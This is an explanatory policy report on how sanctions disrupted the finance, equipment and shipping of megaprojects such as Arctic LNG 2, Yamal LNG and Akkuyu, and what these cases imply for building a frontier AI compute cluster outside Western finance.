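# What sanctioned megaprojects show about building frontier AI compute outside Western finance

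## What sanctions cut off from a large project, and which projects are the evidence

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments use in foreign policy. They may aim to change another state's behaviour, keep it from gaining military capabilities, or just make one of its policies more expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) lists many forms, including embargoes, export controls, limits on loans and investment, frozen property and visa bans. A firm that trades in ordinary goods can often find another buyer or seller, but the builder of a very large project has a harder time because the project takes years, depends on a few specialised suppliers abroad and earns nothing until it works.

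States under sanctions have continued to build gas plants, a nuclear power station, pipelines and supercomputers. These projects are evidence about whether a state or company without access to Western lenders and suppliers could still build a frontier cluster, a linked set of accelerators large enough to train AI models near the current state of the art. Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic used in training and running AI models.

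The main case is Arctic LNG 2, a plant on Russia's Gydan Peninsula that liquefies natural gas so that ships can carry it. Novatek, the private Russian gas company in charge, planned three production lines, called trains, each making 6.6 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas (LNG) a year. *Novatek expects to launch third Arctic LNG 2 train in 2025* (LNG Prime, 2021) put the planned cost at about $21.3 billion, of which the partners wanted to raise about $11 billion from outside. Novatek held 60%, and France's TotalEnergies, the Chinese state companies CNPC and CNOOC, and a Japanese consortium held 10% each. The US Treasury put the project on its sanctions list on 2 November 2023, according to *TotalEnergies completes transfer of 10% in Arctic LNG 2 to Novatek subsidiary* (TASS). By late August 2026 TotalEnergies had handed over its share, which brought Novatek to 70%. TotalEnergies is still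 owed about $1.3 billion in shareholder loans, which Arctic LNG 2 can repay only if sanctions permit.

### The rules and their deadlines

Primary sanctions forbid a country's own citizens, firms and banks from dealing with a named target. The best-known US instrument is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals. The Treasury blocks any property that a listed company has within US jurisdiction, and Americans generally may not do business with it. Once the company behind Arctic LNG 2 was listed, American banks could not lend to it and American manufacturers could not sell to it. The sanctions also affect foreign firms, because much of the world's trade is in dollars and passes through banks under US jurisdiction. But *What are Secondary Sanctions?*, published in The Dispatch, describes a loophole: a third country can step in as the alternative buyer and seller.

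Under secondary sanctions, a government threatens foreign firms or banks with penalties if they deal with a sanctioned target. A shipowner in Asia, for example, has to choose between one Russian customer and access to the American financial system. The Atlantic Council (2019) argued that even the threat is enough to change what many non-US companies do, though it conceded that people disagree about exactly what counts as a secondary sanction. In a September 2024 case, the US State Department accused a gas carrier named New Energy of switching off its tracking system, loading at Arctic LNG 2 and passing the cargo to another ship at sea. Washington then sanctioned the carrier, its registered owner, its commercial manager and a second vessel under the same management, according to the law firm Willkie (2024).

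Export controls require a licence to ship listed goods or technology to certain users or countries, and a government can tighten them into an outright ban, as the EU did in April 2022. The EU already restricted sales of oil-refining equipment to Russia, and it added items for liquefying natural gas to the same annex, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *EU Adopts Fifth Package of Sanctions Against Russia*. The EU could therefore affect Arctic LNG 2, which was then under construction with technology from the German company Linde, without naming the project.

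Many sanctions come with a wind-down period between the announcement and the date when deliveries must stop. When the Treasury listed Arctic LNG 2, it also issued a licence that gave companies 90 days, until 31 January 2024, to wind down their dealings with the project (S&P Global, 2024). High North News pointed out that the deadline fell around the time the plant was due to start up.

These wind-down periods vary a good deal in length. Under the EU's equipment ban, Western manufacturers had until 27 May 2022, less than two months, to ship goods that Russian customers had ordered before 26 February. The ban covered even equipment the customer had already paid for, according to The Barents Observer's *New sanctions deal fatal blow to Russia's Arctic LNG*. In April 2026 the EU prohibited technical help and finance for icebreakers and LNG tankers in Russia with immediate effect, but it gave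 companies until 1 January 2027 to end their contracts for LNG terminal services, according to the law firm Ashurst. A builder can use whatever reaches the site before the wind-down period ends, but has to find a substitute for the rest.

### What a large project needs from abroad

A large project needs money, equipment, transport, insurance, skilled contractors and customers. Few countries can supply all six at home for a $20 billion project.

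Much of the money for Arctic LNG 2 was to come as project finance, which is lending that the borrower repays only from the project's income. In the strict form that the World Bank describes, lenders cannot demand compensation from the shareholders if that income falls short. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state lender, signed a project finance loan of up to €1.71 billion for Arctic LNG 2 on 30 November 2021 (*Project Financing for Arctic LNG 2 Project in Gydan Peninsula, Russia*, 2021).

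The Japanese bank is also an export credit agency, a state body that lends or guarantees loans to support its country's exporters or secure its imports. Some governments have a private company do this for them. The OECD's *Export credits* distinguishes direct finance from "pure cover", where the agency insures or guarantees a credit while others lend. These agencies often take on political risks that commercial banks refuse, but a government can decide to end the support.

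Global Trade Review reported in *International lenders plough support into Arctic gas project, German involvement “still pending”* that Novatek's loan package came to €9.5 billion. Russian lenders put up €4.5 billion, which left €5 billion for other lenders, including two Chinese state banks and the Japanese agency. Russia invaded Ukraine within three months.

The equipment ranged from heat exchangers and gas turbines to whole prefabricated sections of the plant, which were to arrive by sea from China. A project like this therefore needs transport both to bring in heavy parts and to take out the product. For an Arctic gas plant, exporting the gas is harder. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Western sanctions on icebreakers stall Russia's Arctic LNG expansion* explains that only special icebreaking carriers can bring the gas to market from November to June. Novatek and its partners ordered 21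 of them, 15 from the Zvezda shipyard in Russia and six from a South Korean yard. They also planned two floating terminals, at Murmansk and Kamchatka, where the icebreaking ships would transfer their cargo to ordinary carriers.

Large projects also need insurance, which is easy to overlook because it costs little compared with steel. Lenders want cover on the plant that is to repay them, and ports want proof that a visiting ship's owner can pay for an accident. In the LNG trade, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, most insurers, shipyards, tanker owners and terminals are either Western or closely tied to world markets. There are also only 772 LNG carriers, compared with roughly 7,500 oil tankers, so sanctioned LNG shipments are much harder to hide than sanctioned oil shipments.

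Skilled contractors bring knowledge that does not come with the equipment. The Zvezda yard was to build its icebreaking carriers with technical support from South Korea's Samsung, while the French company GTT supplied the membranes that hold the liquid gas. Specialists can also leave for reasons unrelated to sanctions, and any estimate of what sanctions did to a project has to count those losses separately. Russia began evacuating its specialists from Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station in March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and in August the site had 25 of them, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026).

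Lenders ask about a project's customers first, even though sales begin only after it is built. If only the project's income repays the loan, a signed long-term purchase contract is a large part of what the lender is lending against. Novatek's partners had agreed to buy the plant's entire output. In April 2021, S&P Global (2021) quoted Novatek's chief executive, Leonid Mikhelson, calling those agreements one of the most important milestones in attracting outside finance.

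All these relationships rest on contracts, and large contracts usually provide for force majeure. The Global Infrastructure Hub defines this as an event, typically outside the parties' control, that prevents one or both of them from performing all or a material part of their obligations. Sanctions can be such an event. In late November 2023 the company behind Arctic LNG 2 notified Novatek that the new US sanctions and a lack of LNG vessels prevented it from meeting its production and delivery obligations, according to *Novatek Issues FM Notices to Arctic LNG 2 Buyers* (2023) by the shipping brokers Poten & Partners. Novatek then sent force majeure notices to its long-term customers for the plant's gas.

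According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cited in The Moscow Times' *Foreign Shareholders Suspend Participation in Russia's Arctic LNG 2 Project* (2023), all of the project's foreign partners then also declared force majeure on their participation and gave up their duties to finance the plant and buy its gas. These companies were part-owners, funders and customers, so Novatek stood to lose funding and sales at the same time, which shows that the six separate needs can fail together.

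### One need at a time, at different stages

Governments can also remove them one at a time, over many years. The first restriction on Novatek came in 2014, when the United States limited its access to Western financial markets. The company had only just committed to Yamal LNG, its earlier Arctic plant, and Chinese state banks did not provide their $12 billion loan until 2016. If a sanction comes before the financing is complete, the owner has relatively little sunk money to lose and can wait, look for another lender or drop the plan.

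A project is in a worse position when sanctions arrive during construction. When the EU banned liquefaction equipment in April 2022, Novatek already had loan agreements and a half-built plant designed around particular machines. The owner can then find a substitute, redesign the plant to do without the missing part, or stop, but each option means delay after money has already been spent.

The United States began sanctioning the project's transport as the first train neared completion. On 14 September 2023 the State Department sanctioned the company set up to run the two floating terminals. S&P Global's *US sanctions pose shipping hurdles for Russian Arctic LNG 2 cargoes* (2023) reported that traders and lawyers expected a shipping bottleneck. In February 2024 the United States also sanctioned Sovcomflot, the Russian shipowner whose carriers were to transport the gas. The plant had started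 work in December 2023, but two months after the Sovcomflot listing it still had not exported any gas, according to *Russia* (2024), from the Warsaw research centre OSW. When loading began in August 2024, Washington sanctioned the ships too, according to S&P Global's *LNG vessel calls at Russia's Arctic LNG 2* (2025). Sanctions at this stage hurt the owner most, because it has already spent the money to build the train and gets no revenue from it.

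The stage at which sanctions hit a project also affects how the damage shows up. A project that loses its lenders early may show only a postponed start date, with little spending to measure. A finished plant without ships to carry its output can look like both an engineering success and a commercial failure, so it would be misleading to compare the two projects only by years of delay.

### The Iranian cases and the rest

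Bushehr, a nuclear power station on Iran's Gulf coast, belongs to the country's Atomic Energy Organisation. Russia signed a contract for the first reactor in 1995 and another for two more in 2014 (Eruygur 2026, *Russia’s Rosatom says construction of 2nd power unit at Iran’s Bushehr plant*). The first, of 915 megawatts, joined the grid in 2011, and the other two, of roughly 1,000 megawatts each, are under construction. Bushehr has no single sanctions date because the United States imposed a broad trade embargo on Iran in 1995, and the UN Security Council banned many nuclear supplies in December 2006 but exempted equipment for light-water reactors, the type at Bushehr.

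South Pars phase 11 is one block of the offshore gas field that Iran shares with Qatar, and the block's planned output is about 56 million cubic metres a day. The gas belongs to the Iranian state. In July 2017 the National Iranian Oil Company signed a development contract with Total (now TotalEnergies), CNPC and the Iranian company Petropars. In May 2018 the United States announced that it would restore its sanctions, including secondary sanctions.

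Iran LNG, a state-controlled project, was meant to liquefy gas from the same field for export, in two trains with a combined capacity of about 10.5 million tonnes a year. The EU banned the sale of key LNG equipment to Iran in July 2010. Neighbouring Qatar ships around a fifth of the world's LNG, much of it from the same reservoir. Iran is skilled at smuggling oil, but it had not managed to develop an LNG export project when the Elcano Royal Institute wrote about it.

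Yamal LNG, Russian gas pipelines and supercomputers built under export controls supply further evidence on particular points.

### A frontier cluster as a building site

A frontier AI cluster is an industrial plant built around tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, each packaged with fast memory that feeds it data. The accelerators sit in servers with ordinary processors and storage. A network of switches and cables, much of it optical, connects the servers closely enough for them to work on a single training run.

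The rest of the project is more familiar. The site needs a grid connection or its own power station, with transformers, switchgear and backup supply. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so the site also needs pumps, pipes and chillers to remove it. It needs a building to hold all this, and operators to replace failed parts and keep the software running.

The largest AI clusters are comparable in scale to large energy projects. They cost billions or tens of billions of dollars, in the same range as Arctic LNG 2, and draw hundreds of megawatts or more, in the range of what Bushehr's first reactor produces.

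A sanctioned cluster may share only some of the six needs with a gas plant or a reactor. Accelerators, like liquefaction machinery, are specialised equipment from very few suppliers, but a larger number of weaker chips might be an adequate substitute. A cluster's output needs no icebreaking ship, so the transport problem may disappear, or it may move to incoming deliveries. Lenders, insurers and foreign customers may matter less if a government pays for the cluster and uses it itself.

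## Replacing Western loans and payments

Sanctions take money away from a project in four ways. Lenders withdraw promised loans, partners stop paying their share, and banks block payments the owner has already sent. The remaining lenders may also charge more, and the debt runs for longer if the project is late. A rich state can replace a missing loan with its own money, but that doesn't help much if no bank will transfer the money across a border to the people building the project.

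### Yamal LNG found other lenders

Yamal LNG, Novatek's first Arctic plant, is the best evidence that a sanctioned company can replace Western loans. *Russia's Yamal LNG circumvents sanctions with $12B in Chinese loans* (Soldatkin and Astakhova, 2016) puts the plant's cost at $27 billion, of which $18 billion to $19 billion had to come from outside lenders. After the United States limited Novatek's borrowing in 2014, Société Générale, the project's financial adviser, left, as did two Western law firms. Novatek then raised the money mainly from Chinese and Russian lenders, in euros, roubles and yuan rather than dollars, according to *China Eximbank provides EUR 4.279 billion loan* by AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese state lending.

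The Russian state first put 150 billion roubles, about $2.3 billion, into the project from its rainy-day fund, and the state-controlled lenders Sberbank and Gazprombank supplied another €3.6 billion. In April 2016 the Export-Import Bank of China and the China Development Bank signed 15-year loans of €9.3 billion and 9.8 billion yuan. The Chinese loans totalled about $12.1 billion, roughly two-thirds of the outside money the project needed. BDC Magazine's *Chinese lend $12bn for Russian gas plant* (2017) reports that the parties had expected to sign more than a year earlier and that US sanctions complicated the talks. Oil prices also fell during those months, which made lenders elsewhere wary of new gas plants, so sanctions may not explain the whole delay.

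The wait seems to have delayed the plant only slightly. When the loans were signed, the first train was 65% complete and Yamal's director said that construction was on schedule. He had an interest in saying so, but the first cargo left in December 2017, the year he was aiming for, and all three trains were running by November 2018. The Chinese banks began paying out in July 2016, according to Yamal's own accounts, as reported in Reuters' *Russia's Yamal LNG gets $880 M from Chinese loans* (2016).

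China provided most of the loans for Yamal and got more than interest in return, because it was also a part-owner and a large customer. The state oil company CNPC already owned 20% of the project and had agreed to buy 3 million tonnes of gas a year for 20 years. A Chinese state investor, the Silk Road Fund, then bought 9.9% from Novatek for about €1.1 billion and lent the project €730 million. The US restrictions of 2014 were also narrow. They limited Novatek's access to American capital but didn't forbid dealings with the plant, so Chinese banks could lend to it without losing access to the dollar system.

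### Arctic LNG 2 lost its lenders after they had signed

Novatek expected to do the same for Arctic LNG 2, with more Western help. Arab News' *International lenders back $9.5bn financing for Russian gas project* (2020) describes a 2020 document under which the China Development Bank was to lend $5 billion and the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) $2.5 billion. Italian, French and German agencies were to support another $2 billion in total.

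Novatek announced a €9.5 billion package in November 2021. Enerdata's *Russia's 19.8 Mt/year Arctic LNG 2 project secures loans worth US$10.8bn* reports that up to €2.5 billion was to come from Chinese institutions and up to €2.5 billion from JBIC and other lenders with export credit cover. Even before the invasion of Ukraine, China's share had shrunk to a little over half of what Novatek had hoped to get from one Chinese bank. Russian banks were to lend the rest and were already the backup for foreign lenders. LNG Prime's *Arctic LNG 2 amends loan with Russian banks* reports that they had agreed to lend up to €5.7 billion, with the final amount depending on how much foreign lenders provided.

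Most of the package was probably still undrawn when the lenders signed it. By the end of September 2021, the project had financed about 52% of its planned capital spending, or about $11 billion of $21.3 billion, according to AidData's *China Eximbank and CDB provide EUR 2.5 billion of debt financing*. The new loans, worth $10.8 billion, would have covered roughly the rest.

The Western part of the financing stopped within months. In March 2022 the Italian state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti and the Russian arm of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo put their €500 million loan to Arctic LNG 2 on hold. Fonte's *Italy freezes loan for Russian Arctic LNG 2 plant* cites people close to the deal who said that the project had received none of the money, although the agreement remained in place. GTR's *JBIC halts financing for Russian LNG project* reports that JBIC, which had promised up to €1.71 billion,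 later confirmed that it had paused disbursement after reviewing its Russian projects. JBIC did not say how much it had already paid.

The prospect of further sanctions was enough to make both lenders stop more than a year before the United States put Arctic LNG 2 on its sanctions list. When the Italians froze their loan, the White House was still saying that sanctions had so far spared the energy sector. A Russian decree of March 2022 then gave foreign creditors another reason for caution. It made Russian borrowers repay lenders from "unfriendly" countries in roubles unless the authorities allowed otherwise.

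It is unclear from the public record whether the Chinese banks paid out their loans to Arctic LNG 2. AidData's entry for the project draws on 49 sources, 17 of them official, and lists a commitment of €2.5 billion but no payout or cancellation. Its entry for Yamal lists a first withdrawal in July 2016. This difference is evidence against large Chinese payments to Arctic LNG 2, but it is weak because a borrower under sanctions has good reason to publish less. The Chinese loans were meant to pay for the construction contract with a group led by France's Technip Energies. In April 2022 Technip's chief executive warned that EU sanctions were making that contract harder to carry out, which may have left less for the loans to pay for.

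According to the Elcano Royal Institute, China commonly supplies the capital or technology that Western sanctions keep out of Russian LNG projects. For finance, this pattern is well documented at Yamal but remains an assumption at Arctic LNG 2.

### Partners who stopped paying but stayed on as owners

The partners were supposed to cover about half of Arctic LNG 2's cost themselves, partly by lending to the project company. TotalEnergies said in March 2022 that it would provide no more capital, which affected construction because someone else had to pay its 10% share. In April 2022 it wrote down $4.1 billion, mainly on Arctic LNG 2, according to LNG Prime's *TotalEnergies books $4.1 billion impairment charge on Arctic LNG 2*. The write-down was an accounting estimate of what TotalEnergies had lost and took no cash out of the project.

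The Chinese state company CNOOC seems to have kept paying for longer. AidData's *CNOOC provides shareholder loan for Arctic LNG 2 Project* shows the balance of CNOOC's loan rising from 5.98 billion yuan at the end of 2022 to 8.22 billion a year later. Interest at the estimated rate of 5.97% would account for only about 0.36 billion of that 2.2 billion increase, and currency movements might account for some more. The rest was probably new lending, perhaps $200 million, which CNOOC would have paid after Western lenders had stopped, either before the US listing of November 2023 or shortly after it.

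That listing stopped the other partners. An industry official told Reuters that CNPC and CNOOC had both asked Washington for exemptions, but by late December they and the other foreign shareholders had reportedly declared force majeure. Kommersant, citing unnamed Russian government sources, also reported that Novatek would now have to finance the project by itself.

Japan's largest payment came a month later, on 30 January 2024, when the state agency JOGMEC repaid banks about €814 million, one day before the US wind-down period ended. The borrower was Japan Arctic LNG, the Dutch company through which JOGMEC and the trading house Mitsui hold their 10% stake. S&P Global's *JOGMEC repays loan guarantee for Japan Arctic LNG* (2024) explains that the company's loan contracts required early repayment once the United States had listed the project. JOGMEC paid because it had guaranteed the debt.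 None of this money went to or came from the plant. The episode shows that sanctions on a project can make its shareholders' own debts fall due early, which is a good reason for a company to avoid such partnerships.

Partners at other sanctioned projects have left, as Total and CNPC did at Iran's South Pars phase 11. The partners at Arctic LNG 2 stopped paying but kept their shares. TotalEnergies' chief executive, Patrick Pouyanné, said that Novatek proposed a transfer soon after the November 2023 sanctions, according to a report carried by Euronext. Cevrioglu (2026) reports in *TotalEnergies se retire du projet russe Arctic LNG 2* that President Putin approved the deal only on 3 June 2026 and that the companies completed it that August. The sanctions that stopped the partners from contributing also gave Novatek a small benefit, because they stop the project from repaying the partners' earlier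 loans, including those from TotalEnergies.

No published account shows how the bills have been divided since December 2023. If the foreign partners have paid nothing, the money must have come from Novatek, Russian lenders, the plant's own sales once they began, or undisclosed Chinese loans.

### Akkuyu had the money but could not deliver it

Akkuyu, Turkey's first nuclear power station, has a different problem because Rosatom, the Russian state company building it, will also own and operate it. Russia therefore has to get its money into Turkey for years before it earns any back. The plant's four reactors will have a combined capacity of 4,800 megawatts and cost about $24 billion.

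In the summer of 2022 Russia's Gazprombank sent $3 billion through the American bank Citi to the plant's account at Turkey's Ziraat Bank, and a little over $2 billion through JPMorgan. US officials then asked JPMorgan to block the next $2 billion. These details come from the Wall Street Journal's reporting, carried in To Vima's *Moscow has $2 billion stuck at JPMorgan*. Some later reports describe a single $3 billion transfer, most of which JPMorgan stopped, but they cite the Journal's investigation, so the original is the better source. Both versions put the frozen amount at roughly $2 billion.

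American authorities could freeze a payment from Moscow to Ankara because it was in dollars and went through American banks. The US Justice Department suspected that Russia's central bank had secretly funded a $9 billion Gazprombank loan behind the transfers, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia used US banks to send billions to Turkey*. Investigators also concluded that some of the money was going into a Russian dollar reserve abroad. Rosatom replied that all the money sent to Turkey had gone to construction, contractors and social obligations, according to www1.ru's *Росатом ожидает возврата замороженных в банке JPMorgan средств на строительство АЭС «Аккую»* (2025).

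Justice Department officials wanted a court to confiscate the $2 billion, but the White House and the State Department were nervous about it. The Biden administration did not formally seize the money, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. But Rosatom did not get it back. Russia's chargé d'affaires in Ankara has since said that the freeze slowed construction and that Moscow still hopes the money will be released (RTVI, *Россия рассчитывает на разблокировку средств для АЭС «Аккую»*).

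Akkuyu ran short of money partly because of American banks and partly because of an ordinary tax dispute between Turkey and Russia, so sanctions don't explain the whole shortfall. bne IntelliNews' *Critical delay hits Russia’s building of Turkey’s first nuclear plant* describes another $7 billion that failed to arrive, and says Turkey had apparently not met Russian demands for tax exemptions. Nuclear Engineering International's *Akkuyu NPP hit by payment snags* also blames part of the financing trouble on Turkey's failure to meet such demands.

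Rosatom also paid for equipment that it never received. Siemens Energy of Germany was to supply parts for the substation that connects the plant to the grid. The company told Reuters that it had delivered some parts long before, but that German export licences for the others had not come through, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Rosatom's chief executive, Alexey Likhachev, said the customer had paid in advance and then had to pay extra to buy and install a replacement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia’s Rosatom plans legal action over non-delivery of Siemens Energy parts*. The replacement came from China.

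Estimates of the resulting delay have grown. In September 2024 Turkey's energy minister, Alparslan Bayraktar, put it at a few months, according to Hayatsever and Sezer's *Turkish nuclear plant delayed by withheld Siemens parts*. He later put it at a year and a half, according to www1.ru's *Replaced "Germans" with China* (2025). The first reactor, which Rosatom had expected to start in 2025, was still being commissioned in August 2026, with the Chinese equipment in place (Петров, *Не в одни ворота*, 2026). The frozen money and the missing parts held up the same reactor during the same years, so separate estimates of the delay from each should not be added together.

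Hungary's Paks II nuclear project had similar problems to Akkuyu. The Hungarian state company running the project would not authorise payments after the United States sanctioned Gazprombank, which was providing the guarantee. The company offered to accept another bank, but the Russian side didn't name one, and invoices from several of Rosatom's subcontractors went unpaid, according to Direkt36's *How US sanctions crushed Hungary’s Nuclear Plant Project*.

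Arctic LNG 2 lost ships the same way. Sanctions left the Russian shipowner Sovcomflot unable to pay South Korea's Hanwha yard for three icebreaking gas carriers. Hanwha cancelled the orders, finished the ships at its own expense and looked for other buyers, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. Similar ships for Yamal had cost about $320 million each. The Russian state owns Sovcomflot and could surely have found the money, but Sovcomflot had no acceptable way to send it.

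### What dearer credit and delay add to the bill

Interest builds up on a project's loans long before the project earns anything, and the owner usually adds it to the debt. Suppose an owner borrows $10 billion evenly over four years. When the project opens, the average dollar has been outstanding for two years, so with yearly compounding the interest is about $10 billion × ((1 + r)² − 1), where r is the annual rate. If the project opens two years late, the exponent rises from two to four.

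| Annual rate | Where the rate comes from | Interest if on time | Interest if two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16% | Yamal LNG's Chinese euro loans at signing, 2016 | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 5.97% | CNOOC's loan to Arctic LNG 2, as AidData estimates it | $1.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 18% | Assumption for expensive borrowing at home | $3.9 billion | $9.4 billion |

The Yamal rate was 3.3 percentage points above a European benchmark, which was slightly negative at the time, and rose to 3.55 points above it once the plant was complete. The Chinese banks also charged a 2% management fee, or about $240 million on the $12 billion. These terms were not harsh. CNOOC's rate is a less reliable guide to market rates because CNOOC was a shareholder lending to its own project.

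A rough way to estimate Yamal's sanctions premium, the extra price that a sanctioned buyer pays, is to compare its rate with what the China Development Bank charged a CNOOC subsidiary to buy into Arctic LNG 2. AidData estimates that the subsidiary paid 0.7 to 0.93 points above the same benchmark. Yamal paid roughly 2.5 points more, which comes to about half a billion dollars over two years on the loan in the table. The premium in the interest rate was probably a good deal smaller than that difference, because a Chinese state company is a far safer borrower than an unfinished plant in the Arctic and would have paid less than Yamal even if nobody had sanctioned Novatek.

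The 18% row is harder to defend as a forecast. Novatek has not published what it pays for the rouble loans that may have replaced the foreign ones. A high rouble rate also overstates the burden on an exporter. If the rouble loses 8% a year against the dollar, an 18% loan costs a company with dollar income about 8.6% a year in dollar terms. A builder with rouble income still pays the full 18%.

The table shows that delay can matter more than the interest rate. At 5.97%, opening two years late adds $1.4 billion, which is more than all the interest on the original schedule. Each month of delay costs more at a higher rate, so borrowing at 18% and opening two years late costs nearly eight times as much as borrowing at 5.97% and opening on time. A state that can lend at low rates at home may therefore lose more money when parts arrive late than when Western lenders withdraw.

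### Can a state simply pay instead?

Russian state support kept Yamal going until the Chinese loans came, but it did not replace them. The state provided 150 billion roubles in 2015, when the project had stalled, and the state development bank VEB added a $3 billion guarantee. Yet the state's direct contribution covered only about an eighth of the outside money, and loans from Sberbank and Gazprombank covered about a fifth. Yamal therefore does not show that sanctions on finance hardly matter if a government wants a project badly enough.

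Arctic LNG 2 is a harder test, because at least €2.2 billion of promised Japanese and Italian money was on hold by mid-2022, excluding anything JBIC had already paid. The first train still started operating in December 2023, but it was already about 69% complete in autumn 2021, before the large loan package was signed. The missing loans would have mattered more for the other two trains, which still needed most of their work. Work on both stopped in spring 2022, and Novatek did not tell its Chinese yards to resume until January 2023. AidData attributes the pause to EU sanctions, which also cut off equipment and foreign staff, so a shortage of money can't fully explain it.

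Novatek itself appears to have less money to spare for the next project. Its profit fell from 493 billion roubles in 2024 to 183 billion in 2025, according to Morozov's *One of Russia's Leading Gas Companies Suffers Profit Slump*, published on the Russian site Pravda.ru. Revenue fell by only about 6%. The company was still profitable, and the figures do not show how much of the fall in profit came from Arctic LNG 2.

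The Russian state is still financing Arctic LNG 2's icebreaking carriers and may have to wait longer to be repaid. Russia's draft budget for 2027 would let the government extend the loans and guarantees for the ships, according to ПРАЙМ's *Правительство может продлить сроки кредитов по танкерам для "Арктик СПГ 2"* (2026). Extending a loan keeps the borrower out of default, but the lender bears the cost of the delay, which doesn't appear in the project's own accounts.

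Russia has also looked for outside money for Akkuyu, and Rosatom has been in talks to sell up to 49% of the plant. Rosatom may just want to share the risk, but the talks suggest that state money is limited. In TASS's *Akkuyu project under Western pressure, affecting costs*, Likhachev said that resistance from foreign banks and suppliers was affecting cost and schedule. Rosatom has an obvious interest in blaming foreigners, and Bayraktar said in October 2026 that construction was going well despite sanctions (ПРАЙМ's *Турция заявила об успешном строительстве АЭС "Аккую" при санкциях* (2026)). Both accounts can be right, since a determined state can keep a project moving even if it costs more and takes longer.

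So state money weakens sanctions on finance, especially when suppliers are domestic and accept the state's currency. It helps much less with bills the project has to pay abroad. Money spent on one project is also unavailable for others. Novatek had planned to decide in 2024 on two more plants, Murmansk LNG and Ob LNG, with a combined capacity of about 26 million tonnes a year, according to Argus' *«Новатэк» примет инвестрешения по двум СПГ-проектам в 2024 г*. Covering for absent partners at Arctic LNG 2 leaves Novatek with less money for those plants, which would also need liquefaction equipment that Western manufacturers are no longer allowed to sell to Russia.

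## Replacing equipment the supplier will no longer deliver

A project can replace a Japanese bank's loan with a Chinese one, but machinery is harder to replace because engineers design a gas plant around particular machines. A replacement of another size or type can force them to redesign much of the plant around it. Arctic LNG 2 shows how serious this problem can be. Its three trains had the same planned capacity but were at very different stages of construction when Western suppliers left in 2022.

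An LNG train works much like a large refrigerator. Compressors push a refrigerant around a closed circuit, and in heat exchangers it absorbs heat from the natural gas until the gas liquefies at about −163°C. The original design for Arctic LNG 2 relied on a single model of gas turbine to power this process, the LM9000 from the American company Baker Hughes.

Novatek assembles each train at its Belokamenka yard near Murmansk by mounting 14 prefabricated modules on a huge concrete platform. Tugs then tow the loaded platform to the Gydan Peninsula. Chinese yards built every module for Train 1, according to High North News' *Russia’s Novatek to Complete Arctic LNG 2 by 2026 Despite Sanctions*. The original start dates below come from LNG Prime's *Russia’s Novatek welcomes first Arctic LNG 2 modules*.

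| Train | Original start date | What it lacked after 2022 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | Some of its turbines | Started in December 2023 |
| 2 | 2024 | All of its turbines | First LNG in May 2025, then about half capacity |
| 3 | 2025 | All of its turbines and most of its modules | Unfinished platform, two modules beside it |

### Deliveries in the wind-down period

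Linde, whose technology cools the gas, and Technip Energies, which was building the plant, kept shipping in the weeks before the EU's equipment ban took full effect on 27 May 2022.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Defusing a “carbon bomb” in Siberia* traces the shipments through customs records and satellite images. Linde's last delivery appears in the Russian customs records on 1 June 2022, five days after the deadline. Linde says it shipped everything within the legal period, which may well be true, since customs officers can register cargo days after it crosses the border. Ukrainska Pravda's *EU companies help Kremlin implement strategic Arctic project* (2023) counts at least three Linde shipments and also says the goods may have arrived before the ban took effect.

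Technip had more to deliver. Its 2019 contract covered engineering, procurement and construction for all three trains, and in April 2022 it opened talks with its client about leaving the project, according to Gas Processing News' *Technip Energies has complied at all times with applicable sanctions* (2023). Le Monde reported that Technip sent hundreds of deliveries before the ban took full effect, and that two modules worth around €450 million followed between August and October 2022, well after the deadline (recounted in Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Technip Energies Shares Plunge After Le Monde Report on Russian Gas Project*).

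Technip Energies denies breaking any rules and set out its position in *Exit from Arctic LNG2* (2023) on the day the story appeared. Le Monde said the two modules help liquefy gas, which would bring them under the ban. Technip called them utilities modules and said it had checked the customs codes of thousands of their components, according to Energy Voice. The company later moved its Arctic LNG 2 work to the United Arab Emirates and sold it in May 2023 to a local firm, Vertex Engineering.

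Other suppliers also kept delivering after the invasion. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective lists turbines from Baker Hughes, supports for very cold pipes from Britain's Hill & Smith, and electrical cables from Italy's Saipem. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that €580 million of European equipment reached the project between May 2022 and January 2024, including more than €220 million in 2023 and €24 million in January 2024. That leaves at most €336 million for the last eight months of 2022, which is less than Le Monde's value for the two Technip modules alone. The two investigations must therefore have counted or valued the goods differently, and €580 million may understate the total Western firms supplied.

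Some of the later deliveries may have been legal. The EU banned categories of hardware and did not name Novatek's project, so a supplier could keep selling anything outside those categories. The wind-down period therefore protected deliveries of the equipment that was hardest to replace, while much of the ordinary equipment could be delivered without it.

### What Train 1 gained from having its parts early

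Baker Hughes shipped only four of about 20 planned LM9000 turbines, and all four went to Train 1, according to Kommersant. Twenty turbines across three trains is nearly seven each, so even Train 1 was probably two or three short.

Novatek seems to have got around this by getting electricity from another source. When Train 1 reached the Gydan Peninsula, Upstream reported that the supporting facilities, including onshore power generation, were 99% complete. It also reported that Novatek had to reconfigure the project's power supply because it could not use Western turbines. The four LM9000s probably drove the compressors, where they would have been hardest to replace, while other generators supplied the electricity, but Novatek has not confirmed this.

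After Technip suspended most of its work, one of its executives roughly predicted the outcome. Interfax's *Technip Energies suspends most work on Arctic LNG 2* reports the executive saying that the company could "complete or partially complete" the first train if no new sanctions came, but that the other two would be "extremely difficult".

Train 1 left the yard in July 2023 and started up that December, still within the planned year. Train 2 was due in 2024 and produced its first LNG in May 2025, at half capacity. Train 1's lead in equipment therefore seems to have saved Novatek at least several months, and probably well over a year if measured by full output. The wind-down period doesn't account for all of that lead, because Train 1 was already about 69% complete in autumn 2021 and Novatek would have had many of its parts before the EU drafted a ban.

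Without heat exchangers, Train 1 would have been a nearly finished plant that could not make LNG. A few weeks of legal deliveries could save years if they brought in parts like these, but almost no time if they brought in cable.

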